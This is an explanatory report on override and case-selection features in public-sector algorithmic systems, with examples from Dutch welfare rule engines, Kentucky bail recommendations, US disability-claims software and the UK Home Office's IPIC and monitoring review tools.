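# Override and case-selection features in public-sector algorithmic systems

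## What are override and case-selection features?

Many public bodies use software to score or rank cases or to recommend action on them, while an official remains formally responsible for the decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives several examples: judges consult risk assessments before deciding on pretrial release or a sentence, child-protection workers consult predictions about which families to investigate, and welfare agencies use algorithms to determine who qualifies for benefits. An override feature lets the official depart from the system's recommendation. A case-selection feature lets the official choose which cases to examine, including cases that the system did not put forward. Both are meant to keep the official's responsibility real, and some laws allow the software to be used only if a person takes part in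 the decision.

### One application, from form to review

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office receives 1,000 applications for income support in a month. One comes from a woman who lost a part-time cleaning job three weeks ago. She fills in an online form, and the office's software adds her address, household and earnings from other government registers. The earnings register still lists her old wage because her employer has not yet reported that her contract ended. An official who notices this at data entry can correct the figure, so that every later step uses the right one.

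Nobody notices. The software calculates a risk score, which is a number or band showing how likely the system rates some outcome for a case. In this office, the outcome is a mistake in the application. The score is only a prediction and does not include a proposed action. A separate set of rules compares her listed income with the legal limit and produces the recommendation "refuse". A recommendation is an output that proposes a particular action on a case.

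Next the software sorts the 1,000 applications into a queue, highest risk score first. The office has enough staff to read the original documents in 200 cases. For the other 800, officials look at a summary screen and confirm the recommendation. Case selection means the choice of which cases an official examines, and in what order, and here the queue mostly determines that choice. The cleaner is in place 640. An official with full access can open any application and its original documents, whether or not the system flagged it, and so could review hers out of turn. Without full access, officials see only a summary of her application with a proposed refusal.

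Suppose an official does open the file and finds the dismissal letter. The official can now override the system by recording a decision that differs from its recommendation. Another official might bypass (or sidestep) the system, deciding the case without using it or its output, by reading the letter and the bank statements and applying the statute by hand. If a bypass ends in the same result that the system would have recommended, no count of overrides will include it.

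After the decision, a supervisor may review the official's reasons, or the applicant may object and have a second official review the decision. These reviews correct individual decisions, but they improve the system only if somebody collects the objections and looks for a pattern in them.

Dutch municipalities use a similar system called Avola, a rule engine (software that turns the text of welfare law into decision rules). It produces a report with advice on entitlement, an explanation of how the law applies to the applicant's data, and the data that proved decisive. Rotterdam has used Avola since June 2022, and the employee who makes the decision may depart from the advice, according to the *Rights of Rotterdam residents* entry in the national Algorithm Register. The Leiden region, which began using Avola in August 2025, gives the same account in its *Assess assistance application* entry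 in the same register. Both entries name incorrect information as the only possible cause of wrong advice.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, are less confident. They studied Avola in an unnamed Dutch city with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil-society groups. One of them, a legal advisor, pointed out that a register entry cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may lack the time to disagree, and they may have to write a justification that quality-assurance staff will check. This was an outsider's concern, and no caseworkers took part in the study. The city's own impact assessment is firmer evidence of a gap: it contained no error figure, only a remark that errors were too marginal to put a number on.

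Without such figures an office cannot tell whether its overrides help. The override rate is the share of all recommendations that officials override. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they override, and the false override rate is the share of right recommendations that they override. Suppose 60 of the invented office's 1,000 recommendations are wrong and officials override 50, so the override rate is 5 per cent whichever 50 they choose. If 36 of those 50 were wrong, the catch rate is 36/60, or 60 per cent, and the false override rate is 14/940, or 1.5 per cent. The office ends the month with 24 + 14 = 38 wrong decisions instead of 60. If only 15 of the 50 were wrong, the catch rate falls to 25 per cent, the false override rate rises to 3.7 per cent, and the office ends with 45 + 35 = 80 wrong decisions, more than if officials had accepted every recommendation.

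The queue also limits how many errors officials can catch. If 36 of the 60 wrong recommendations are among the 200 files that officials read, even a perfect review of those files would catch only 60 per cent of the errors and miss the other 24, including the cleaner's.

### Four powers that people often run together

| Power | In the benefits office | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding one recommendation | An official records "grant" where the system proposed "refuse" | One case, and only one that an official has looked at |
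| Bypassing the system | An official decides from the documents and ignores the recommendation | One case, or all of one official's cases, often with no trace in the statistics |
| Choosing cases | An official opens file 640 before file 12 | Which mistakes anyone has a chance to see; it changes no outcome by itself |
| Changing the system's rules | The office tells its supplier to ignore earnings data more than a month old | Every later application |

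An agency can grant one of these powers without the others. For example, staff may have a broad right to override but no say over the queue. An official can override the same error many times, helping each applicant, while the faulty rule stays in place for the next one. De Troya and colleagues describe how this could happen with Avola. Complaints go back to the caseworker responsible for the case, and if nobody adds them up, nobody files the change request that would lead the developer to correct the model.

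### Discretion at the front line

All four powers concern discretion, an official's freedom to choose among lawful courses of action in a case. Evans, in *Social Services*, quotes a classic definition that extends this choice to "action or inaction". By that definition, an official who leaves file 640 unopened is also exercising discretion.

The standard account of the subject is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980). He gave the name street-level bureaucrats to teachers, police officers, judges, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. He argued that their individual decisions add up to the agency's policy, whatever the legislature or senior management intended. Adding rules does not remove this discretion. American welfare regulations were so long and changed so often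 that staff could be expected to follow only the basic ones. Police officers could not arrest people for every offence they saw. Federal civil-rights officers had so many duties, and so few resources, that they set their own priorities. The last two are examples of case selection from decades before software was used for it.

Lipsky gave three reasons why discretion survives attempts to remove it. Many situations are too complicated for programmed instructions. The work also requires responding to the individual, because the public wants its agencies to be compassionate and flexible as well as impartial. Finally, discretion supports workers' self-regard and clients' belief that workers can help them, which lends legitimacy to the welfare state. He also wrote that heavy caseloads force officials to process people in bulk, and that while some find fair ways to do this, others fall into favouritism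 and stereotyping. Managers try to narrow discretion to secure results, and staff who consider this illegitimate resist it.

Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) later split the concept into professional expertise, value judgements and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, which they applied at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest. In the cleaner's case, knowing that employers report late is expertise, deciding whether to pay her before the proof arrives is a value judgement, and "a letter like this is usually genuine" is a rule of thumb.

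### From the front line to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002) later argued that the officials Lipsky described had largely disappeared from one kind of agency. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* traces the history of student grants in the Netherlands. Officials once judged for themselves whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but could do little except press a button to accept or reject the decision the computer proposed.

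Bovens and Zouridis call this stage the screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials still have a part in individual cases but work through fixed templates and decision trees on a screen. Student grants became more automated under a new law in 1986. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. From about 1996 applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the agency moved towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which software handles routine cases from start to finish. The remaining staff design the systems, manage production, or deal with questions and objections.

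On this account, discretion moves to the people who turn the statute into software. They decide what vague terms mean, which definitions to use and which databases to link, and each choice applies to everyone. For instance, the designers of the student-grant system built in an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court did not accept.

An override feature belongs to the middle stage, screen-level bureaucracy, because earlier there is no recommendation to override and later no official handles the routine case. Bovens and Zouridis had doubts about this stage. They cite a Dutch study from 2000 which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest in a footnote that the screen-level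 bureaucracy may be the "third-best option" of the three. One study is weak evidence for so broad a point, but the point is central to any arrangement in which software recommends and a person decides.

As stated, the claim covers only large "decision-making factories" that handle thousands of cases under if-then rules, and leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing will follow. In a 2020 update, *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens report research that partly confirms the claim and partly qualifies it. Inspectors who worked with such systems still behaved strategically to protect their leeway. In legally complex fields, staff could steer the outcome through the information they entered. A study of two Dutch cases concluded that the technology hides discretion at the operational level rather than shifting it.

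The update also describes case selection. In 2014 a computer made 77 per cent of Dutch child-benefit decisions. Civil servants received the rest, which were cases the system had tagged as possible fraud risks or cases with a foreign element for which the databases lacked the data. Computers decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million annual income-tax returns, and preset fraud-risk rules selected the remainder for tax officials. These officials had real discretion over the files that the software selected for them.

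### Why keep officials' freedom, and why limit it

One argument for keeping human discretion is that it helps with unusual cases. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, argue that an official who meets a new situation can rethink the criteria before deciding, whereas an algorithm applies the criteria it already has and changes, at best, after someone has reported the mistake. In the Netherlands, for example, a public prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis report that the law no longer allowed this under the automated system that began in 1990.

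A more everyday reason is missing information. The invented office's rules use only the earnings field, while an official can read a letter or call the employer. Accountability is another reason, since an official can give the applicant reasons and answer for them, while Bovens and Zouridis found it far from clear to whom the designers answer. But this reason is weaker than it looks, because an official can fairly answer only for what she was able to see and change. Green warns that agencies and vendors may shift the blame for a faulty algorithm onto the person at the end of the process.

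The case for limiting discretion rests on how officials have used it. In the United States, for example, roughly 1,500 administrative law judges in 162 offices hear disability claims. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes wide disparities between judges, which an early study linked to subjective factors and which persist today. The agency's appeals staff found that nearly all errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts. The agency's response included software that adjudicators can use to check their own draft decisions for about 30 kinds of quality problem.

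Bias and favouritism are harder to excuse. Dutch officials gave some women smaller grants because women could sew their own clothes. At other times, the department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Discretion can also skew results unintentionally. Alkhatib and Bernstein note that women ask for exceptions less often than men, so an office that grants exceptions on request may favour men.

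Replacing officials with software does not remove these problems. Green lists government algorithms with high error rates and with biases against women, minorities and people on low incomes. Bovens and Zouridis warn of a "digital rigidity" that is arbitrary in its own way, because it ignores the circumstances of the case. A compromise is therefore appealing, in which software provides consistency and an official provides individual judgement. It depends on officials being able to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and they can fail by accepting bad recommendations or by rejecting good ones.

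Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) applies the term to cases where people had the information to detect the error but still deferred. An official with this bias refuses the cleaner even though her dismissal letter is open on the desk. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes as resistance to relying on algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform human judgement. It leads officials to override correct recommendations.

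## How does a system steer officials, and what would it take to break that influence?

An official who accepts a wrong recommendation may just be doing what the screen makes easiest. Designer intent means the outcomes and ways of working that the people who commission and build a system want it to produce. Where an official still decides, the system can achieve that intent only by influencing her decisions, often through nudges, which are features that steer a choice without removing options or changing formal incentives much.

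### How a design reaches the official

Six features could push an official in the invented benefits office to refuse the cleaner's claim. When she opens the file, the software has already selected "refuse", and this default stands unless she changes it. The earnings register fills the top of the screen, while the dismissal letter is behind a tab at the bottom. A red banner reads "Income over limit", although a grey line reading "Register last updated five weeks ago" would be just as accurate. Confirming the refusal takes one click, but granting the claim takes four screens and a written reason. This is friction, meaning the extra steps, time or justification that one option requires over another. She might prefer to wait a week for the employer's confirmation, but the menu offers only "grant" and "refuse". Each month her supervisor receives a list of her overrides, but not of the recommendations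 she accepted.

The last two features can do more than nudge officials. An official cannot choose "wait" if the software has no such option, and a list of overrides changes her incentives if it affects her appraisal. Even removing an option only from the recommendations can have large effects. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American agency that detains migrants, removed "release" from its risk-assessment software's possible recommendations. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, cites an estimate that this halved the number of releases.

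Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2024), in *An ‘interface first’ bureaucracy*, offer a more systematic way to look for such features. They interviewed 12 senior civil servants, 19 welfare advisers and 19 claimants about Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people, and identified five elements of interface design from the interviews. The right-hand column below applies each element to the invented office.

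| Element | In Universal Credit | On an official's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring data input | The online form blocks the next page until the claimant fills in every field in the right format | No field exists for "job ended, employer has not reported it yet" |
| Interaction architecture | Claimants and staff exchange messages in an online journal, where some replies come only from "an agent" | The official can message the claimant but not the team that wrote the rules |
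| Operative controls | The home page has buttons for several tasks but none for an appeal | "Confirm" is a button, and "override" is an entry in a menu |
| Prompting and priming | Texts and emails warn claimants that payment will stop unless they report their income | A red banner announces that income is over the limit |
| Integrations | A claimant who reports a health condition online then gets a paper form by post | Register data arrives automatically, while the official must open letters one at a time |

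Such details can have legal consequences. With a paper form, a claimant could send in an incomplete claim, correct it later and keep the original claim date. The Universal Credit form does not allow this, so a claimant who cannot work out how to enter a service charge of 79p may lose days of benefit. Claimants also cannot upload a document until a member of staff sends them a link. One told Meers and colleagues that this had led to a sanction, because the claimant could not submit evidence in time to explain a missed appointment. A design aimed at claimants can therefore also steer officials by limiting the evidence that reaches them.

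However, most of these examples concern claimants' screens, and none of the interviewees was a front-line official. Interviews also cannot measure how much a feature changes decisions. The typology has no category for monitoring overrides, because that mostly happens away from the screen.

### When officials' freedom breaks the influence

Supporters of override features can reply that none of this settles the decision. The screen may favour "refuse", but an official has to press the button and is free to press the other one. Her choice would then be a break, meaning a point where an official's own choice can interrupt the path from the designer's intent to the decision. This argument relies on five further premises about her position, any of which can fail even if the override button stays on the screen.

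She has to know that she can override the system. If her training covered only the confirmation screen, and the manual calls overrides "exceptions for technical faults", she may never think to use one for the cleaner. Universal Credit claimants have a similar problem. Their award letters carry appeal rights, but an adviser told Meers and colleagues that people seemed unaware of them, because the explanation sits behind a link.

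She also needs a reason to disagree. This can come from information the software lacks, such as the dismissal letter, or from a way to check the information it used, such as the date of the register entry. An official who sees only a proposed refusal and a summary with the old wage has neither. The refusal follows correctly from the figures in the summary, so even a careful official would confirm it.

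An override button may give an official less authority than it seems to. Suppose the software recommends refusing a claim and she presses "grant". The software then sends the file to a team leader, who must approve every override but not decisions that follow the recommendation. The official can suggest a different outcome, but the team leader decides whether the applicant gets paid.

Officials can lack the time to override a system even when everything else they need is in place. Suppose that confirming a recommendation takes one minute and reading a full file takes 20. An official with 400 minutes and a target of 100 files can read at most 15 of them in full and must confirm the other 85 from the summary. If each full reading ends in an override that takes another ten minutes to justify, she has time to override only 10 of the 100 recommendations, even though nobody has forbidden her to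 override more.

Finally, overriding the system must not be riskier for her than following it, because otherwise an official who puts her own position first will refuse the payment. If she pays the cleaner and the letter turns out to be forged, her name is on the override and on her supervisor's list. If she confirms the refusal and the letter was genuine, the cleaner has to object, and the office will probably blame the register.

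This last condition is easy to overlook because the official may have everything else she needs. The recommendation changed the decisions of Kentucky's bail judges even though they had the legal power to decide as they saw fit. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that they could override a recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", over the telephone.

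### A recommendation without a new prediction

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer interviews the defendant and phones a judge, usually within 24 hours. The officer describes the defendant and the alleged offence and reports the defendant's risk level. The judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. Albright calls release without that requirement "lenient bail".

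*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist of 12 questions that determined the risk level. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a previous felony conviction added 1. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard the level but not the points.

On 8 June 2011 a state law began recommending that judges grant lenient bail to low- and moderate-risk defendants. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants and left the checklist unchanged. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 per cent of cases. Recommending lenient bail only for scores below 4 would have matched that rate. The legislature recommended it for all scores below 14, so the recommendation was clearly designed to get judges to release more people without money bail.

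Albright used about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She first compared the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, the control group. The recommendation raised lenient bail by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 per cent. Lenient bail rose at every score from 0 to 13. On these figures, judges still required money in about half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise, so a recommendation can have a large effect even when officials often override it.

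She then looked only at cases close to the line between scores of 13 and 14. After the law took effect, defendants just below the line were 13.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.1 percentage points. Judges had always heard "moderate" for defendants just below the line and "high" for those just above it, and those just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. She estimates the recommendation's effect as the difference between the two gaps, 7.6 percentage points, which is almost half of the 16 per cent base rate for defendants who scored 14.

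The main threat to these results is that the same law also required judges to consider the risk level. Any who had previously ignored it therefore received a new prediction and a new recommendation at the same time. Albright tested for this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The results implied that judges had already consulted the level in about 81 per cent of cases, and correcting for the rest lowered the estimate from 7.6 points to 6.2. The correction is rough because it relies on less than three months of data from before the law. But she also found a rise of 14 to 15 points among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and judges hardly needed a label to see that these defendants were low-risk.

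Albright argues that a recommendation matters even to a judge who already has the prediction, because it changes who takes the blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a defendant released on lenient bail commits a crime, but when a judge requires money and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether release would have been safe. This gives judges who worry about their reputation a reason to be harsh, and Kentucky's judges are elected. Once the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame for a bad outcome.

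Some invented numbers illustrate her model. Suppose that a judge loses 1 point of reputation for jailing a defendant and 10 points if a defendant given lenient bail commits a crime or misses a court date. Suppose also that half of the defendants who must post money stay in jail. The judge's average loss is then 0.5 points with money bail and 10 times the probability of misconduct with lenient bail, so the judge will require money whenever that probability is above 5 per cent. If the recommendation halves the blame for misconduct, from 10 points to 5, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. A defendant with an 8 per cent risk now gets lenient bail, even though the predicted risk is the same.

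The data fit this explanation but do not prove it, because Albright observed judges' decisions, not their motives. Her direct evidence about blame is anecdotal, such as New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Kentucky's judges may also have respected the legislature's view of what bail is for, or some may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The study does show fairly convincingly that the effect did not depend on new information about the defendant, so an agency can change what its officials do by adding a proposed action to an unchanged risk score.

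The judges' freedom also made outcomes less equal by race. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, although it was the same for everyone with the same score. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both groups had received lenient bail at similar rates. Most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Across all risk levels, the gap between white and Black defendants after the law was 9.3 points. It would have been 3.3 points if the recommendation alone had decided every case.

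### Reasoning that the software makes hard to record

A system can also influence officials without recommending anything. For more than a decade, examiners who decided disability claims for the US Social Security Administration used the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. It took them through the five legal steps of a claim: whether the applicant is working and earning above a set amount, whether the impairment is severe, whether it matches one on an official list, whether the applicant can still do past work, and whether they can do any other work. Each answer determined which screen came next. The program then produced a Disability Determination Explanation, which set out the reasons for granting or refusing the claim.

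Talbert argues that such a program can keep lawful reasoning out of the explanation for a decision. The law may let an examiner reach a decision by several routes, but those that the screens make hard to use tend to be left out. A court that later reads the explanation cannot tell whether the examiner considered an argument and rejected it or had nowhere in the software to enter it, and the applicant has nothing to challenge. An override button would not help, because the examiner may reach the result she wants and still be unable to record why.

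His main example is weaker than the argument, because the change it describes blocked a legal mistake. In version 9.0 of eCAT, the agency stopped examiners from using rule 204.00, one of its medical-vocational rules, to "direct" a determination. These rules combine what work an applicant can still do with age, education and work experience. A rule directs the determination when the applicant matches it exactly, and otherwise serves only as a framework for judgement. Under the Social Security Administration's *Using Rule 204.00 as a Framework for a Determination* (2024), this rule can never direct a determination. The Social Security Administration (2024) explains elsewhere in its manual that the rule involves limitations other than physical strength, such as anxiety or poor eyesight, which need individual assessment. Examiners could still use the rule as a framework to grant or refuse a claim.

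An earlier inspection provides better evidence. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) describes a state agency where only one of four offices had received training from the eCAT team. In the other offices, most examiners reportedly decided the claim without eCAT and filled in the screens afterwards. The inspectors found that the resulting explanations did not always contain the whole rationale. In effect, these examiners bypassed the tool but left a record that looked like normal use. Lack of training was part of the cause, so the bypass cannot be attributed to the tool's design alone.

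Examiners could still record some unusual reasoning in eCAT, which had text boxes for certain difficult points, such as an applicant close to an age at which the rules change. How much examiners write in such boxes probably depends on how the screen presents them. In the system that replaced eCAT, agency policy called for an explanation of how an applicant's mental limitations would affect work. Under the Social Security Administration's 2019 notice *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*, examiners could put that explanation in a text box marked optional, which a busy examiner could easily leave empty. Talbert writes about eCAT as if it were still in use, but according to a September 2024 archive comment on the same notice, eCAT no longer exists.

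### The case for structure

Features that make one line of reasoning hard to record can also make another hard to skip. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) reviewed 500 claims that examiners had decided without a doctor's sign-off, 366 with eCAT and 134 without. It checked whether the files addressed four questions that agency policy required where relevant. There were 11 failures in the files without eCAT and none in the files with it. In six of the 11, the examiner had not addressed the applicant's symptoms and whether the applicant's account of them was credible.

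Examiners who used eCAT granted 39.1 per cent of claims, compared with 50.0 per cent for those who did not. The national rate that year was 35.7 per cent, so the SSA Office of the Inspector General saw the lower figure as a possible sign of more consistent policy. The reviewers did not check whether any decision was correct, so the lower rate could reflect fewer unjustified grants or more unjustified refusals. The two groups of claims had similar characteristics but were not randomly assigned. An earlier internal study at one state agency had found no significant change in quality with eCAT.

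Structured forms can help claimants too. A self-employed Universal Credit recipient told Meers and colleagues that an annual review had found a year of monthly claims for £49 instead of £41. At the time, the system accepted expenses as free text. It later required a separate line for each item and price, which took longer but, in the recipient's view, left less room for mistakes.

These cases support a broader reply to the worry about steering, which is that a system's designers are sometimes just carrying out the law. An official who resists them may then be treating some people worse than the law allows. In such cases it is legitimate to nudge officials towards the lawful policy, at least if the public can see who chose it and officials can still depart from it for a good reason. Kentucky's recommendation meets these conditions quite well. An elected legislature passed it openly to reduce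 the number of people in jail, and a judge needed only a few words to override it. The immigration agency's removal of "release" from its software meets them much less well. According to Talbert, the agency made that change by reconfiguring the system, without the public notice and comment that American law usually requires for binding rules. He proposes that agencies consider such a procedure whenever a compulsory system both limits lawful reasoning and produces the official record.

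The reply also assumes that the software states the law correctly. Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, examined 71 American court dockets about disability, unemployment and food benefits. Outcomes departed from the law where statutes had been translated incorrectly into code. Court cases overrepresent failures, so they cannot show how common such errors are. But where an error exists, every default and prompt that favours the software's answer steers officials away from the law, and applying the software consistently repeats the error for every applicant in the same position.

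## How is an override built, and what makes it easy or hard to use?

Designers make seven choices that determine how easy an override is to use, and the official never hears about most of them. The table applies them to the cleaner's claim in the invented benefits office.

| Choice | Makes overriding easier | Makes overriding harder |
|---|---|---|
| Who may override | Any official who handles the claim | Only a team leader |
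| Direction | "Refuse" can become "grant", and the reverse | Officials can turn "grant" into "refuse" only |
| Reasons | The same reasons for accepting and overriding | A written reason for overriding and none for accepting |
| Approval | A supervisor samples all decisions afterwards | A second official must sign every override |
| Time to undo | A mistaken acceptance stays open for weeks | An acceptance takes effect at once |
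| Log | Covers acceptances and overrides alike | Lists only overrides, by official |
| Next run | The override also corrects the record | The same recommendation returns next month |

An agency may have good reasons to choose the settings on the right. It may want a second signature where a wrong override could lead to a death, and a written reason helps people find faults in the rules. Some agencies also make the recommended action the default. With the Allegheny child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, for example, the highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor intervenes.

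The last row is easy to underestimate. Suppose the outdated wage stays in the register and the software recommends refusing the cleaner in each of three monthly runs. If officials catch 60 per cent of wrong recommendations, and each month's check is independent, the chance that she is never wrongly refused is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent.

### A returns case in IPIC

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), first piloted in 2016, to select people for immigration enforcement. IPIC applies sets of fixed rules and uses no machine learning. One set proposes steps to prepare people for removal from the country. Another suggests who could report to the authorities digitally, and a third picks cases to share with other departments, which may then charge for hospital treatment or stop benefits. *Automated Discrimination*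 (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, lists IPIC among the immigration tools that the government is trialling or using.

The Home Office released redacted training manuals for IPIC after freedom-of-information requests. The fullest account of them is Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office*, a complaint the London-based campaign group filed in August 2025. It is an opponent's reading of partly redacted documents and draws on no interviews with caseworkers, but it follows the manuals closely enough to reconstruct what caseworkers see in the returns service, which prepares removals.

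The caseworker starts with a queue that someone else has arranged. A "manager" (an access level in IPIC, not a rank) sets up a work group, chooses the enforcement step it will handle and assigns caseworkers to it. A function called "get next" then uses preset filters to order the recommendations they receive. The filters that the Home Office left readable cover personal details, reporting dates and locations, and can include or exclude people of particular ages or nationalities. The Home Office's equality assessment mentions using filters to find people for charter flights, so a manager with seats to fill on a flight to one country could put its nationals first.

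The manual quoted by Privacy International lists reviewing the allocation filters among the powers that come with manager access, although Privacy International in places describes caseworkers as setting these filters themselves. A caseworker without manager access sees which case comes next but not the setting that put it there. Rejecting a recommendation doesn't override the setting either, because it removes one person from her list without bringing back anyone the filters left out.

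When a caseworker opens a case, she finds tabs for personal details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal, harm, family status and vulnerability. The manual tells her to check the Home Office's two main casework databases as well, before deciding whether IPIC has "appropriately recommended" the person. In principle, this gives her the independent information she needs to disagree with a recommendation, but according to Privacy International, she lacks guidance on what to look for there and how to weigh it. A lawful decision to detain someone, for example, depends on how long removal will take, what risk the person poses and how vulnerable they are, and may also depend on expert evidence. The manual for digital reporting gives even less guidance, telling caseworkers to check that the personal details are correct and to accept a recommendation only if it was appropriate.

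She then has three options.

| In the returns service | Accept | Reject | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | None; she only has to confirm | One from a menu, with an optional text box | One from a menu |
| Time to change it | 5 days | 20 days | Open until she accepts or rejects |
| Further work | Enter the action in the main casework system | Update other systems so that the recommendation does not return | May ask a manager for advice |

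In the returns service, an official who rejects a recommendation must choose a reason from a drop-down menu, but one of the choices is "reason not listed", and the text box after it is optional. The rules for people refused status under the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers European citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit, work the same way. The rules for sharing cases with other departments seem stricter, because a caseworker apparently has to add an explanation if no listed reason fits. Some accounts make rejection sound harder than it is under the returns and EU Settlement Scheme rules. Privacy International says in an article about the tool that officials have to explain a rejection, and the complaint's legal argument refers to justifying one in writing.

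In the returns service, rejecting a recommendation therefore takes one more selection than accepting it. The extra work is slight in a single case, but it recurs with every rejection. The Home Office's evaluation of the IPIC pilot noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working. Privacy International treats this as a sign of rubber-stamping, but staff would also accept more recommendations if the rules had become better at finding suitable cases, and the complaint gives no figures that could distinguish between these explanations. The evaluation also found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and it recommended changing the menu. This finding is more telling, because a caseworker who chooses "not listed" and skips the text box has met the requirement without telling the people who maintain the rules why she rejected the recommendation.

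### Undoing a decision, and stopping it from coming back

Privacy International regards the time limits as another nudge, because a caseworker has 20 days to reverse a rejection but only 5 to reverse an acceptance. After five days, she can no longer reverse an accepted removal case in IPIC, even if she accepted it by mistake or new medical evidence arrives. According to the manual for digital reporting, which uses the same limits, staff should change an accepted recommendation only if they made a mistake. The manual has no such guidance for rejected recommendations.

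A more innocent explanation is that accepted cases have to move on to the next team while rejected ones can wait. The practical effect also depends on what happens after day five. The Home Office told the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. For digital reporting, someone has to set the person up separately. An official could therefore still stop at this later stage, and accepting a recommendation creates work too. Officials may not reconsider the merits at that point, and the manuals do not require them to.

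After rejecting a recommendation, the caseworker has to update the other databases, or IPIC may recommend the same person again. This is sensible in one respect, because it corrects the problem at its source instead of leaving the correction in a list of overrides. But it also leaves the extra work to the caseworker who disagreed. If she is in a hurry and only presses "reject", a colleague may get the same recommendation later.

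Errors are hard to correct when staff have no working way to report them to the source, as another Home Office system shows. In October 2024 the ministry introduced Helios, a new platform for border watch lists. Under the old system, a dedicated team had corrected errors in real time. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), Helios users could not amend records and had to report errors to the owner of the original data, but the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to do so. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. People risked being stopped for extra checks at the border because of errors that officers had no effective way to correct.

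IPIC keeps a good record of its own recommendations. A function called "find someone" takes a person's Home Office reference and shows every action the system has recommended for them, which group received each recommendation, whether staff accepted, rejected or held it, and the date. It is unclear whether every user can run this search. The Home Office keeps recommendations for at least five years, and managers can produce reports on all activity over a week, a month or six months. An official with access to the search can therefore see whether a colleague rejected the same recommendation last year, and the Home Office could calculate an override rate for each set of rules.

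How an agency uses such a log matters as much as having one. In the rules for sharing cases with other departments, managers check a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations and can reverse either. This is the only check in the manuals for wrong acceptances. However, the same manual also instructs managers to alert the team that writes the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". An unusual number of rejections may point to a faulty rule, but so may a long run of acceptances in which nobody has found anything wrong, and the complaint describes no similar instruction for those. It also does not specify how many rejections are too many, and caseworkers who do not know the threshold may prefer to stay well below it.

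### A review tool that cannot propose an end to monitoring

IPIC proposes one step, which an official accepts or rejects. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) affected officials' choices more narrowly, by never recommending one of the lawful outcomes. It covered people facing deportation whom the Home Office tracks by GPS while they are on immigration bail. Some wear an ankle tag, and others carry a handheld device that records their location in the same way and requires a fingerprint scan several times a day. Policy requires a review every three months, at which officials can leave the monitoring unchanged, move the person from the tag to the handheld device, or end the monitoring.

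The Home Office began using the EMRT for these reviews in November 2022. According to the training materials, a caseworker first collected the evidence in a document: missed reporting dates, flat batteries, tampering with the strap, health problems and barriers to removal. The caseworker then entered the person's identification number in a digital form, and the software filled in details such as the sentence and a harm score, which ran from below 150 to 600. The score placed the person in one of five tiers, and the tier set the minimum time on each device. According to *‘Constantly on edge’* (Hynes and Leslie, 2023), a report for the Public Law Project and two other British charities, people in the lowest tier could expect three months on a tag and 18 months on a handheld device. Those in the highest tier could expect 24 months on a tag, followed by the handheld device indefinitely.

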